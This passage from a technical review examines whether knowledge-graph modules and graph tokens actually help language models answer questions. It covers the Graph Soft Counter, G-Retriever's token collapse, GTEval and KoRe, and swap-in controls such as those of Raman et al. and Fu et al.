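| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.48 | 70.33 |

The soft counter beats QA-GNN with about a thousandth of its weights and scores slightly higher than GreaseLM's 74.2%. When OpenBookQA systems also received relevant science facts as text, the counter raised accuracy from 78.40% to 86.67%, compared with 82.77% for QA-GNN.

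Some of these leads are less certain than they look. The scores for the rival networks come from the QA-GNN paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. On CommonsenseQA's official test, the counter scored 76.2% and QA-GNN 76.1%, a difference of about one question. QA-GNN's original OpenBookQA score, 70.53%, was as high as the counter's, but Wang and colleagues found that it came from choosing the version that did best on the test questions. Even a tie would be remarkable given how much smaller the counter is.

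The larger networks could have matched the counter's score without counting. Wang and colleagues report that the counter's correct answers overlap more with those of the other graph networks than with those of models without a graph. But the answers vary a lot even between training runs of the same counter, and only 69% of the questions were answered correctly in both of two runs.

GreaseLM offers some evidence that networks need the concepts' vectors. Its accuracy on the development questions fell from 78.5% to 60.8% when the nodes started with random vectors, far below the 73.1% of RoBERTa without any graph. With TransE vectors, it was 77.7%. Random vectors are probably worse than none, since GreaseLM passes their noise on to the language model at five layers, whereas the counter never receives concept vectors. The result shows that bad vectors can do great damage, but it is weak evidence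 of how much good ones help.

### Why counting works on these questions

Counting triples is a good strategy on CommonsenseQA because of how crowd workers wrote it. The words they chose to single out the right option are often linked to it by an edge, as "security" is to "bank", so that option tends to collect extra triples. The workers also made up one wrong option themselves, and it need not have an edge to the source concept, so a low count may be enough to rule it out.

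Larger graphs didn't help the counter. It scored 74.48% with only the concepts from the question and the option, usually fewer than 32, and 73.89% with up to 256 nodes. It scored no higher than 74.40% at any size in between. Larger graphs should have helped if many questions depended on a fact about a concept in neither the question nor the option.

It is harder to say which facts the counter relies on. Wang and colleagues list its 30 highest edge weights and treat a high weight as a sign of importance. The nine highest all belong to edges between two concepts in the question, such as "desires" with 0.96. But unless an option repeats one of those concepts, these edges are the same for all five options, so they add the same amount to every score and can't affect the choice. The trained weights are also very different from the ones in the example above. RelatedTo doesn't appear in the list,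 and AtLocation appears only between question concepts, so the two triples that support "bank" would each get a weight of less than 0.04 in either direction.

### Replies from later work

In *Great Truths are Always Simple*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion by removing the language model from QA-GNN and training the graph part alone. It still learned when they reduced each concept's vector to a single number, but it got much worse when they deleted a large share of the edges. By itself, the graph part of the full system correctly answered no more than 60% of the CommonsenseQA development questions, while RoBERTa correctly answered at least 70%.

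Their own system, SAFE, counts paths instead of edges. It describes each path between a question concept and an option concept by its relations and node types, without the concepts' names. A small neural network gives each kind of path p a value x_p, and the graph's score is

Σ_p x_p n_p

where n_p is the number of such paths. Another small network then rescales this sum. SAFE has about 4,700 weights, and Jiang and colleagues report that it matches or beats larger graph networks on five benchmarks. Unlike a count of single edges, it can tell a chain of two relations from the same two relations in unconnected places.

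Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Relation-Aware Language-Graph Transformer for Question Answering*, agree that the relations matter most but reach the opposite conclusion about size. They argue that graph networks are a poor fit for knowledge graphs because they are built around nodes. Their system replaces the graph network with a transformer. It turns every path of one or two edges into a token, for example "jeans, related to merchants, at location shopping mall", and lets these tokens and the language model's output attend to each other. Each path token also contains the difference between the vectors of its two ends, which preserves some of the concepts' meaning. They report the best results at the time on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MedQA.

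### When counting isn't enough

Counting edges can fail on a question that needs several steps. Suppose the question is again who wrote the film that Ridley Scott directed. The graph for the right writer has one edge from Ridley Scott to *Blade Runner* and one from *Blade Runner* to the writer. The graph for a wrong writer might have the same edge from Ridley Scott to *Blade Runner*, but an edge to the writer from some other film. Both graphs contain one edge of each type, so counting edges can't distinguish them. Two graph convolutions can, because only the right writer's vector then contains information from Ridley Scott's node.

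The usual retrieval methods would hide this difference between the two approaches. They keep only nodes that lie on a path between the concepts in the question and those in the answer option, so they would drop the other film. The wrong writer would then have fewer edges and counting would work again, but only because the reasoning had already happened during retrieval.

Other tasks suggest that following edges can matter a lot. For example, the mask that Petersen and colleagues applied to a film graph made most three-step questions answerable. Yasunaga and colleagues trained QA-GNN to answer formal queries such as which people are presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. It ranked a correct answer in its top three for 40% of the queries, compared with 15% for a language model alone. But the language model had no access to the graph, so this comparison can't separate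 the value of the facts from the value of convolutions. Comparing QA-GNN with a counter on the same queries would separate the two.

Graph networks also have limits in longer chains. *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a node's vector mixes information from every path through it and can become overloaded. In addition, these networks combine the relations along a path strictly in order. In a chain of three family relations, combining the first two may produce a relation that never occurred in training, such as great-cousin. Combining the last two first might leave "father's aunt", which a network that has learned about great-aunts could handle, but ordinary message passing can't change the order.

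## Graph networks that write tokens for a large language model

QA-GNN and GreaseLM end in a layer that scores a fixed list of answer options, but a large language model that writes its own answers has no such layer. To connect a graph network to this kind of model, researchers turn the network's output into a graph token, a vector the same length as a word's input vector, and put it in the prompt as if it were a word.

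The idea builds on prompt tuning, in which developers freeze the language model and train a few extra input vectors, known as a soft prompt. These vectors are the same for every question, so they can adapt a model to the kind of answer a benchmark requires but contain no facts about a particular question. A graph token changes with the graph, so it could in principle supply those facts.

### How G-Retriever builds its token

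Much of this research builds on *G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024), a system that first selects a small part of the graph. A sentence encoder converts the question, every node and every edge into vectors. The system then ranks the nodes by their cosine similarity to the question (1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles). The k best nodes receive prizes from k down to 1, and all others receive 0. Edges receive prizes in the same way, but each edge also has a fixed cost. The system then looks for the connected subgraph with the highest total of prizes minus costs, which is known as the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem.

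In the revolving-door example, suppose that "revolving door" has a prize of 2, "security" has a prize of 1, and each edge costs 0.25. Ignoring edge prizes, "revolving door" alone is worth 2. Adding "bank" and "security" requires two edges and raises the total to 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. The search includes "bank", which has no prize, because it connects the other two. It leaves out "library", which would only add a cost.

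WebQSP, the set of factual questions that Verga and colleagues also used, comes with graphs from Freebase that average 1,371 nodes and take about 100,000 tokens to write out. Retrieval reduces such a graph to 18 nodes and 610 tokens.

A four-layer graph network then updates the vectors of the remaining nodes, much as in a graph convolution. The system averages the n updated vectors h_i and passes the result g through a projector, a small network that converts it to the length of the language model's input vectors:

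g = (1/n) Σ_i h_i

t = W₂σ(W₁g + b₁) + b₂

The graph token t comes first in the prompt, followed by the verbalised graph (the same subgraph written as a list of nodes and edges) and then the question. Training adjusts only the graph network and the projector, which together have 31.5 million weights, while the language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, stays frozen. The graph network library PyTorch Geometric now includes this design as *torch_geometric.llm.models.GRetriever*, which also uses one graph token by default.

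### The same graph in two forms

G-Retriever answered 70.5% of the WebQSP questions correctly. Without the graph network, the score fell to 54.6%, and without the verbalised graph it fell to 57.0%. He et al. concluded that the two forms of graph input complement each other.

This conclusion is hard to justify because the model receives the same facts twice, and a correct answer could come from either copy. Removing one copy and retraining also changes more than the facts the model receives. The comparison without a graph network is ordinary prompt tuning, which trains ten vectors with a total of 40,960 weights, while G-Retriever trains 31.5 million. The 16-point drop may be due to the missing graph or the much smaller soft prompt.

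Another of their tests had already suggested that most of the useful information came from the text. They asked models to list the nodes and edges that supported an answer, and checked 100 responses by hand. When a model had only a graph token, 31% of the nodes it listed existed in the graph, compared with 77% for G-Retriever. When asked which animal was in the bushes, the model with only a token answered "a deer" and listed a node for it, although the animal in the graph was an elephant.

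### Nearly identical tokens

In October 2026, Di Francesco and colleagues examined what the graph token contributes. They reproduced G-Retriever on its three benchmarks:

- ExplaGraphs asks whether arguments support or contradict each other, and comes with graphs of about five everyday concepts. It has 554 test questions.
- SceneGraphs asks about images, using graphs of the objects in them. They used the first 2,000 test questions.
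- WebQSP has 1,628 test questions.

Di Francesco and colleagues also varied the graph network, replaced Llama 2 with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, and fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. In every case, the tokens for different questions were almost the same, with average cosine similarities between 0.985 and 0.998. They call this token collapse. The part of a token that varied between questions was only 4% to 12% as long as the average token. Before the projector, the similarities were between 0.42 and 0.69, so the graph networks produced different vectors for different graphs and the projector made them nearly identical.

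Small differences could still matter, so they kept the trained weights fixed and replaced the token. They also trained a separate version that replaced the graph network's output with a learned constant, which went through the same kind of projector. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Retriever | 85.56 | 81.35 | 70.33 |
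| Average token for every question | 85.38 | 81.00 | 68.49 |
| Token from another question | 84.30 | 80.15 | 69.41 |
| Token set to zero | 3.61 | 11.30 | 10.69 |
| No verbalised graph | 66.43 | 30.20 | 41.34 |
| Learned constant, trained separately | 85.56 | 81.40 | 71.25 |

To judge these differences, they first measured how much the scores vary by chance. Running the same weights on the same WebQSP questions a second time changed the score by 1.04 points, because tiny rounding differences in the graph network changed many of the generated answers. They therefore counted a difference only if it exceeded 2 points and had p < 0.05 in McNemar's test, which is based on the questions that only one of the two versions answers correctly.

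The average token on WebQSP shows why both rules matter. Its loss of 1.84 points has a p-value of 0.03, which many papers would report as an effect. But in another control, swapping tokens between questions lowered the score by 1.72 points, with a p-value of 0.015, even though the tokens differed only in about the fourth decimal place. Judged by the p-value alone, these tokens would also seem to carry information.

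No replacement with an average or borrowed token passed both tests. Recomputing the token from a graph with scrambled nodes, edges or relations changed the score by less than a point. The probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, a more sensitive measure, fell slightly on WebQSP with a borrowed token, but by less than the paper's threshold for that measure.

Setting the token to zero, by contrast, reduced the score on ExplaGraphs to 3.6%. ExplaGraphs has only two possible answers, so the model had mostly stopped giving either of them. The model therefore needs the token, but mainly as a soft prompt, and the learned constant works at least as well for that purpose.

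The constant also explains the original ablation. On WebQSP, the constant scored 71.25 with the verbalised graph, while prompt tuning with the same text scored 52.21. Neither has a graph network, so the 19-point difference must come from the projector or the larger number of trained weights.

Removing the verbalised graph lowered the score by between 19 and 51 points. Part of this drop is probably because the model was tested on prompts unlike those it was trained on, since He and colleagues' version trained without the text did better on WebQSP (57.0% against 41.3%). But even when the token was the only remaining source of facts, replacing it with the average token changed the score by about a point at most.

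Using more tokens didn't prevent the collapse. Di Francesco and colleagues tested three later systems, GRAG, GRETPool and GraSP, on WebQSP with G-Retriever's retrieved graphs. These systems use 1 to 100 tokens per graph, and their tokens had similarities of 0.998 to 1.000. Replacing a question's tokens with those from another question changed the scores by less than a point. GraSP still answered 81.5% of the questions correctly, so a system can score well even when its tokens have collapsed. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

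### Why the tokens collapse

The sigmoid in the projector may be one reason the tokens are alike. Near zero, σ(x) ≈ ½ + x/4, so the sigmoid adds ½ to every dimension and divides the differences by four. The vectors (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2) have a cosine of −1, but after the sigmoid they are about (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), with a cosine of 0.98. The projector therefore makes tokens alike even before training. With random inputs of length 10, the average cosine was 0.992.

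The other suspect is the training objective. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If the text lists the whole retrieved graph, a token computed from that graph cannot reduce the uncertainty any further:

I(answer; token | text) = 0

The token might still make the model's task easier, but nothing in the training objective requires it to differ between graphs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning*, make a related argument about models that train only on written answers. They add a second loss that trains the model to reconstruct the graph from its hidden states at the graph tokens, and they report improvements on four datasets. This loss makes the hidden states retain the graph, but it doesn't ensure that the answers depend on the graph.

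Di Francesco and colleagues tested both suspected causes on ExplaGraphs by replacing the sigmoid with GELU and using a graph network that they had trained separately and then frozen.

| Graph network | Projector | Similarity of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answers | Sigmoid | 0.997 | 85.56 |
| Trained on the answers | GELU | 0.914 | 73.29 |
| Trained separately, frozen | Sigmoid | 0.992 | 84.48 |
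| Trained separately, frozen | GELU | 0.323 | 57.76 |

The tokens became clearly different only when both changed. Accuracy then fell to about what a model would get by always giving the more common answer (58.8%). A single token apparently couldn't both describe the graph and serve as a stable soft prompt. The sigmoid can't fully explain the collapse, because GraSP's tokens also collapsed and its projector uses tanh, which maps zero to zero.

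### Repairing the token

The repair uses a separate token for each of the two jobs. In the first stage, the graph network is trained without the language model to make its output for each graph closer to the sentence vector of the correct answer than to those of about 2,000 other answers. For ExplaGraphs, which has only two answers, the target is the verbalised graph. The network also receives the question so it can pick out the relevant nodes. In the second stage, the graph network is frozen, and training adjusts a GELU projector for the graph token and a separate constant token that serves as the soft prompt.

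The average similarity between tokens fell to between 0.10 and 0.20. To test whether the model used the graph, Di Francesco and colleagues computed the token from another question's graph while still giving the network the right question. The last column shows the result.

| Language model and benchmark | G-Retriever | Repaired | Repaired, wrong graph in the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ExplaGraphs | 85.56 | 85.74 | 84.30 |
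| Llama 2, SceneGraphs | 81.35 | 72.50 | 67.20 |
| Llama 2, WebQSP | 70.33 | 69.90 | 67.94 |
| Qwen2.5, ExplaGraphs | 74.37 | 83.94 | 84.30 |
| Qwen2.5, SceneGraphs | 76.05 | 72.65 | 66.15 |
| Qwen2.5, WebQSP | 57.13 | 65.79 | 63.70 |

The wrong graph caused a loss that passed both significance rules on SceneGraphs with either language model and on WebQSP with Qwen, so in these cases the answers depended on the graph in the token. With Llama 2 on WebQSP, the loss passed both rules only after the researchers removed the verbalised graph, which suggests that this text normally makes the token's information redundant.

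On SceneGraphs, where the token's graph mattered most, the repaired system did worse than the original. With Llama 2, it scored almost nine points below the learned constant. Even the loss from a wrong graph overstates how much the right one helps. Substituting the average token, which describes no particular graph, lowered Llama 2's score on SceneGraphs by only 1.4 points, so most of the 5.3 points lost with a wrong graph came from the wrong graph misleading the model. With Qwen, the average token lowered the score by 7 points, so the right graph did help the repaired system there.

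On WebQSP, the repair raised Qwen's score by almost nine points, but encoding the wrong graph in the token lowered it by only about two. The rest of the gain may come from the question, which the graph network now receives, or from the separate soft prompt. With Llama 2 frozen, the best repaired version scored 72.73 on WebQSP, although its graph network never received the names of the nodes. The language model got those names only from the verbalised graph, and the token mostly carried information about the question and the likely answer.

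A token can also contain the graph without the model using it. On ExplaGraphs with Llama 2, a simple linear model could partly recover the verbalised graph from the repaired token. It typically ranked the right graph 41st out of 277, compared with 139th for a constant token. Yet giving Llama 2 a token from the wrong graph had no clear effect on its answers. Conversely, the original G-Retriever with Qwen lost 4.5 points on ExplaGraphs when its token came from another graph, even though its tokens had a similarity of 0.998.

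### Changing the instructions

Graph tokens are also common in node classification, where a model has to say, for instance, which research field a paper in a citation network belongs to. In May 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, tested six such models with a procedure called GTEval. It leaves the graph tokens as they are and changes the instructions in four ways:

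- Rephrasing keeps the task but changes the wording.
- Relabelling replaces the categories with broader ones, so that "Machine Learning" becomes "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".
- Reversing asks for the least likely category.
- Randomising replaces the task with an irrelevant sentence about ducks planning a concert.

The table gives each model's average over its own datasets, so the rows are not directly comparable. For reversed instructions, the score is the share of previously correct answers that the model no longer gives. For irrelevant instructions, it is the share of responses that name no category.

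| Model | Original | Rephrased | Relabelled | Reversed | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.3 | 81.5 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| InstructGLM | 82.4 | 56.4 | invalid | 14.6 | invalid |
| GOFA | 70.0 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GraphGPT | 54.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 82.4 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.5 | 35.7 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| GraphTranslator | 26.6 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 70.7 | 91.1 |

LLaGA handles new wording well, but it still names a research field when the prompt is about ducks. It seems to have learned to map graph tokens directly to categories, almost regardless of the instructions. The high scores on the right overstate how well models follow instructions, because any change of answer counts as a success under reversed instructions. A model that answers erratically, as GraphTranslator may do given its original accuracy of 27%, can score well without following the instruction.

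Zhang and colleagues then trained LLaGA on rephrased and relabelled instructions. Its accuracy with new labels rose from about 16% to 90% on their three datasets, and its accuracy with the original instructions also rose slightly. When given irrelevant instructions, however, it now named a category every time, so the training had not taught it to follow instructions in general.

In another test, they rewired the citation links with an attack designed to mislead graph networks. A plain graph convolutional network's score fell from 63.3% to 16.7%, and the score of LLaGA, which relies on graph tokens alone, fell from 89.8% to 54.4%. The scores of GraphGPT and TEA-GLM hardly changed. These two models also receive the paper's text in the prompt, so they probably use it and largely ignore the links, as G-Retriever does.

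Some of the findings favour graph tokens. LLaGA's tokens separate the research fields more clearly than the vectors its projector computes them from. A graph network trained on the tokens could also predict missing links about as well as one trained on those vectors. The tokens therefore contain information about both a paper's topic and its place in the network.

The best of these models also classify nodes more accurately than a language model that receives the graph as text. On the citation network Cora, LLaGA reached 87.5%, while GPT-3.5 reached 67.2% from each paper's own text alone and 69.4% when the prompt added the titles and categories of neighbouring papers. On a network of arXiv papers, LLaGA reached 74.4%, while GPT-3.5 reached 54.2% without the neighbours' information and 47.4% with it. GraphTranslator, another graph-token model, scored only 26.6% on the arXiv papers.

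The comparison is also uneven, because only LLaGA had trained on these tasks. With rephrased instructions, GPT-3.5 with neighbours reached 80.8% on Cora. The plain graph network, with no language model, scored 89.9% on Cora, though LLaGA beat it on the medical network Pubmed (92.1% against 80.9%).

### KoRe: facts as codes

*KoRe* (Cavicchini, Giunchiglia and Staiano, 2026), also published in May, uses graph tokens to supply facts, whereas the models in GTEval classify nodes. For a question about one entity, KoRe takes that entity's triples from Wikidata, up to a limit, and a graph network combines them into the vector of the central node. KoRe then represents this vector with 20 choices from a codebook of 128 learned unit vectors, instead of projecting it directly.

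At each step, KoRe picks the code c whose direction is closest to the remaining vector r, then removes the part of r that lies along c:

r′ = r − (r·c)c

For r = (3, 1) and a codebook with only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first choice is (1, 0), which leaves (0, 1), and the second is (0, 1), which leaves nothing. The vector (3, 2) produces the same two choices, so the codes lose some detail. A small network then converts the 20 codes into 20 graph tokens for Qwen3-8B, which KoRe also fine-tunes lightly with LoRA.

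This limits what the tokens can hold. A choice among 128 codes carries at most 7 bits of information, so 20 choices carry at most 140 bits. Picking out one of a million entities takes about 20 bits, so the tokens could identify at most seven entities exactly, even if they recorded no relations. The graphs in the experiments contained up to 100 edges in one dataset and up to 10,000 in the other two. KoRe probably conveys a rough description of the entity, and the language model fills in the details with information from its training. Consistent with this, a version with only 5 choices did about as well as one with 20 on the validation set of Tri-REx, the main training dataset (30.9% and 31.2%).

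For each test, the table gives the share of answers for which the model ranks every token of the correct answer first, followed by the share for which it ranks every token in its top ten. KoRe-base was trained only on Tri-REx, whose test entities never occur in training, while KoRe-QA was also trained on SimpleQuestions.

| Version | Tri-REx | SimpleQuestions | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without facts | 3.8 / 22.3 | 1.8 / 23.3 | 0.1 / 19.2 |
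| LoRA without facts | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 1.4 | 0.4 / 2.0 |
| Facts as text | 33.9 / 75.9 | 6.2 / 82.5 | 1.8 / 41.7 |
| KoRe-base | 28.1 / 63.5 | 24.5 / 46.9 | 23.8 / 58.5 |
| KoRe-QA | 24.3 / 56.9 | 51.5 / 77.8 | 51.4 / 86.0 |

Compared with writing the facts as text, KoRe cut the average prompt from 677 tokens to 63 on WebQSP, and from about 250 to between 64 and 70 on the other two datasets.

The model's accuracy when given facts as text is harder to interpret. Cavicchini and colleagues suspect that, without fine-tuning, the model often begins with a conversational phrase instead of the answer. This would explain why it ranks the answer's tokens first in only 6.2% of the SimpleQuestions tests but in the top ten in 82.5%. By the top-ten score, text beats both versions of KoRe on Tri-REx and SimpleQuestions, and loses only on WebQSP. The experiments don't include a fair comparison, which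 would fine-tune the model with facts as text in the same way as KoRe.

LoRA without facts controls for the extra training, and it failed completely. This supports the idea that KoRe-base depends on its graph tokens, but the control is weak because it does worse than the untrained model. It also wasn't trained on SimpleQuestions, so we can't use it to tell how much of KoRe-QA's lead comes from training on question answering. Giving KoRe another entity's tokens would test its dependence on graph tokens more directly, as the test with mismatched concepts did for cross-attention.

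KoRe also covers only facts one edge away from the entity. For the question of who wrote the film that Ridley Scott directed, the graph around Ridley Scott contains *Blade Runner* but not its writers.

### Classifying nodes and answering factual questions

Node classification suits graph tokens because a node's label can be predicted from a summary of its neighbourhood. Papers mostly cite papers in their own field, so averaging over the neighbours strengthens the signal for that field. Choosing among 40 fields requires only about 5 bits, which a single vector can easily hold. Writing out the abstracts of all the neighbouring papers instead would make the prompt very long.

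Answering a factual question usually requires one exact name from one triple. When G-Retriever averages the vectors of 18 nodes, the node with the answer contributes only one eighteenth of the result, and the projector would have to preserve enough of that contribution for the language model to spell out the name. With the verbalised graph, the language model can copy the name directly from the text. Facts as text also work for entities that never occurred in training, without requiring a projector to handle their vectors.

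The results of He and colleagues fit this difference. GraphToken, a system that supplies only a graph token, matched G-Retriever on ExplaGraphs, where there are two possible answers (85.1% and 85.2%). It scored far lower on SceneGraphs (49.0% against 81.3%) and WebQSP (57.1% against 70.5%), where the model has to name an object or an entity. The ExplaGraphs result is weak support for graph tokens, because Di Francesco and colleagues found that a model whose token came only from the question still scored 77.6% there without the verbalised graph.

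A graph token would have a clearer purpose if it described something that the text leaves out. G-Retriever computes its token from the same 18 nodes that it writes into the prompt. If it instead computed the token from the other 1,353 nodes of an average WebQSP graph, a comparison with the learned constant would show whether the language model can use information that the text doesn't contain.

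## Tests that swap in wrong or random knowledge

An added module can raise a score without supplying any facts, as happened when the learned constant replaced G-Retriever's graph token. A module adds weights and usually involves further training. It may also act as regularisation, disturbing the model in a way that keeps it from memorising its training examples.

In *K-Adapter*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) report figures that separate two of these effects. They froze RoBERTa's 355 million weights and trained adapters of 42 million weights, which take RoBERTa's hidden states at three depths as input. The factual adapter learned to name the relation between two entities in 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences that match Wikidata triples. Another adapter was trained without triples and learned only grammar, by finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. The table gives F1 for naming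 an entity's type (OpenEntity and FIGER) and the share of trivia questions answered exactly right (SearchQA and Quasar-T).

| Version | OpenEntity | FIGER | SearchQA | Quasar-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 76.23 | 77.83 | 59.01 | 40.83 |
| Adapter without prior training | 76.17 | 77.90 | – | – |
| Grammar adapter | 76.89 | 79.18 | 61.15 | 45.66 |
| Factual adapter | 77.53 | 80.42 | 61.85 | 46.20 |

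The adapter without prior training barely improves results, so Wang and colleagues attribute the trained adapters' gains to knowledge rather than to the extra weights. But the grammar adapter achieves about half of the factual adapter's gain in entity typing, 75% of it on SearchQA and 90% on Quasar-T, so much of the gain doesn't require facts about entities. Training the factual adapter with shuffled relation labels would show how much the facts add.

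### What each comparison measures

A full control needs three scores: N without the module, M with matched facts, and R with facts from other questions in both training and testing. The total gain then splits into two parts:

M − N = (R − N) + (M − R)

R − N is the gain the module achieves without the right facts, and M − R is the gain the right facts add. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) calls these gains priming and targeting. The models it tested had to recognise values such as security or tradition in political texts, with the help of 58 short entries that define and contrast the values. Given the whole document, a fine-tuned encoder gained 0.027 in F1 from random entries and only 0.003 more from relevant ones. Gemma 3 12B, which had no training on the task, gained 0.001 and 0.020. The total gains are similar, but only Gemma's depended mainly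 on getting the right entries.

Yeste and Rosso retrained the encoder with random entries because a swap made only at test time also gives the model unfamiliar input. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading such a swap can be. Its frozen Qwen2.5-3B sorts news articles into categories and receives a user's past articles through an input prefix and gated cross-attention. These histories aren't triples, but the same reasoning applies.

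| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4 |
| None at test time, after training with histories | 74.5 |
| None in training or testing | 77.1 |
| A random other user's | 69.2 |
| Assembled from other users, with the same categories and similar text | 78.4 |

The history improves the score by 2.3 points compared with a model that never had one. Removing it only at test time overstates this benefit, lowering the score by 4.8 points, and swapping in a random history overstates it far more, lowering the score by 10.1 points. Most of the 10.1-point loss comes from the change of topic, since swapping in a history on the same topics lowers the score by only 0.9 points.

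A control for knowledge graphs therefore needs different kinds of wrong facts. Replacing (bank, RelatedTo, security) with a triple about fish tests whether the model's output depends on the fact's topic, while replacing it with (library, RelatedTo, security) tests whether the output depends on the fact itself. Random facts can also be right by accident. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) warns that random passages from the same collection sometimes contain a correct answer, and recommends measuring how often this happens.

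### Raman and colleagues: damaging every edge

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained graph networks on top of BERT with ConceptNet, froze all the weights, and then damaged every edge. One method gives each triple the relation to which a scoring model assigns the lowest plausibility. Others reconnect each edge to a node that wasn't a neighbour, or delete all but ten edges. The most elaborate method uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that picks implausible relations while keeping accuracy as high as possible. For example, it changed (print, Antonym, handwritten) to (print, NotDesires, handwritten). The table shows accuracy for MHGRN, one of the networks that the developers of the Graph Soft Counter later pruned.

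| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph module | 53.41 | 62.00 |
| Original graph | 57.21 | 68.00 |
| Least plausible relations | 52.22 | 67.60 |
| Reconnected edges | 52.22 | 67.00 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.00 | 67.60 |
| Relations chosen by the policy | 55.52 | 67.70 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.99 | 66.40 |

Raman and colleagues' conclusion that extensive damage to the graph has little or no effect on performance holds on OpenBookQA but not on CommonsenseQA. There, the simple kinds of damage removed the entire gain, so MHGRN did depend on the graph. The policy preserved about half of the gain, but it was trained with a reward for right answers, so it may have turned the relation labels into hints. MHGRN did not ignore relations, since the least plausible ones lowered its performance.

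The last row is stronger evidence against the graph's usefulness on OpenBookQA. With the graph vector set to zero, no information from the graph can reach the answer, yet the system keeps 4.4 of its 6 points. Training with the module must have improved BERT or the final layers, unless the difference comes from variation between training runs.

Raman and colleagues also asked people to rate the paths that received the most attention on questions MHGRN had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original paths for CommonsenseQA scored 0.08 for usefulness and the policy's altered paths scored 0.12, so even true triples rarely looked like reasons for the answer.

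### Hou and colleagues: how much knowledge was absorbed?

K-Adapter stores knowledge in its weights, so there are no facts to swap at test time. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, instead compared entity vectors before and after the training that adds the knowledge. They trained a small network to turn an entity's old vector into one that shares as much information as possible with the new vector. The network can use attention to draw on the entity's neighbours in the knowledge graph. If a neighbour's attention weight is above 0.1, the triple connecting it to the entity counts as absorbed.

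By this measure, K-Adapter absorbed 28.9% of its triples. The triple giving Adam Smith's birthplace as Kirkcaldy just passed, with a weight of 0.108, while the one giving Barack Obama's date of birth had a weight of 7 × 10⁻³¹. Fewer than 0.01% of the triples for dates of birth and death passed. The number of sentences about a triple had almost no correlation with its weight (−0.006). Hou and colleagues estimate that ERNIE also absorbed less than 30% of its triples.

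To check the method, they retrained K-Adapter on only the 10% of its training sentences that express absorbed triples. F1 was 75.95 on OpenEntity, compared with 75.94 with all sentences, and 76.59 on FIGER, compared with 76.69, so most of the training corpus was apparently unnecessary for these two tasks. They report that training on the discarded sentences instead gave worse results.

The 28.9% figure is much less certain. Hou and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.1 for convenience. An entity's attention weights sum to 1, so at most nine of its neighbours can have weights above 0.1, and a country with thousands of triples will seem to absorb almost none of them. The method also ignores relation labels, so it can't show whether K-Adapter learned that Smith was born in Kirkcaldy or that he died there.

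### Fu and colleagues: random facts and pure noise

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the control on five systems. These were ERNIE, KnowBERT, K-BERT, LUKE (which adds Wikipedia entities to RoBERTa) and KeBioLM (which adds medical concepts to a biomedical model). They fine-tuned and tested each system with the right knowledge, with random entries from the same source, and in some cases with Gaussian noise (random numbers). The table gives averages over five training runs, as accuracy for KnowBERT and F1 for the others. A dash means the paper has no comparable figure.

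| System and task | No added knowledge | Right | Random | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | – |
| ERNIE, entity types (Open Entity) | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, reading comprehension | – | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| KnowBERT, word senses | – | 69.53 | 69.25 | – |
| ERNIE, relations (FewRel) | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | – |

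In every row except the last, correct and random knowledge did about equally well. Fu and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation among many, that the injected vectors work like data augmentation, which varies training examples to prevent memorisation. In support, they found that correct, random and noisy input all narrowed the gap between ERNIE's training and validation loss.

The random versions of most systems still contain real knowledge. ERNIE, KnowBERT and KeBioLM had already learned from correctly matched entities before fine-tuning, and Fu and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning. That earlier training could explain why the random versions still beat the models without added knowledge. K-BERT is a cleaner test because it adds triples only during fine-tuning and has no extra weights. Random triples still produced 1.4 points of its 1.5-point gain, although the score without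 knowledge comes from the original K-BERT paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gain.

On FewRel, ERNIE scored 2.3 points higher with the right entities than with random ones. Fu and colleagues distrust this result because the difference between two TransE vectors can reveal the relation that the model has to name. But the graph lacked FewRel's own facts, so any such leak would have to be indirect. Knowledge injection is also supposed to provide vectors that predict an unseen relation from related facts. I therefore count the FewRel result as evidence that ERNIE can use its entities when a task depends on them.

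### Three explanations for the same result

If a model does equally well with a damaged graph, it may be ignoring the graph, it may have learned the facts in pretraining, or the benchmark may not require them. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) had three models propose solutions to 100 problems in battery research and measured the share of a graph's triples whose objects appeared in the output. For Mistral-7B, this share was only 0.5 percentage points higher with the real graph than without any graph. Mistral may have ignored the graph or produced the same content from memory, and this score can't distinguish the two.

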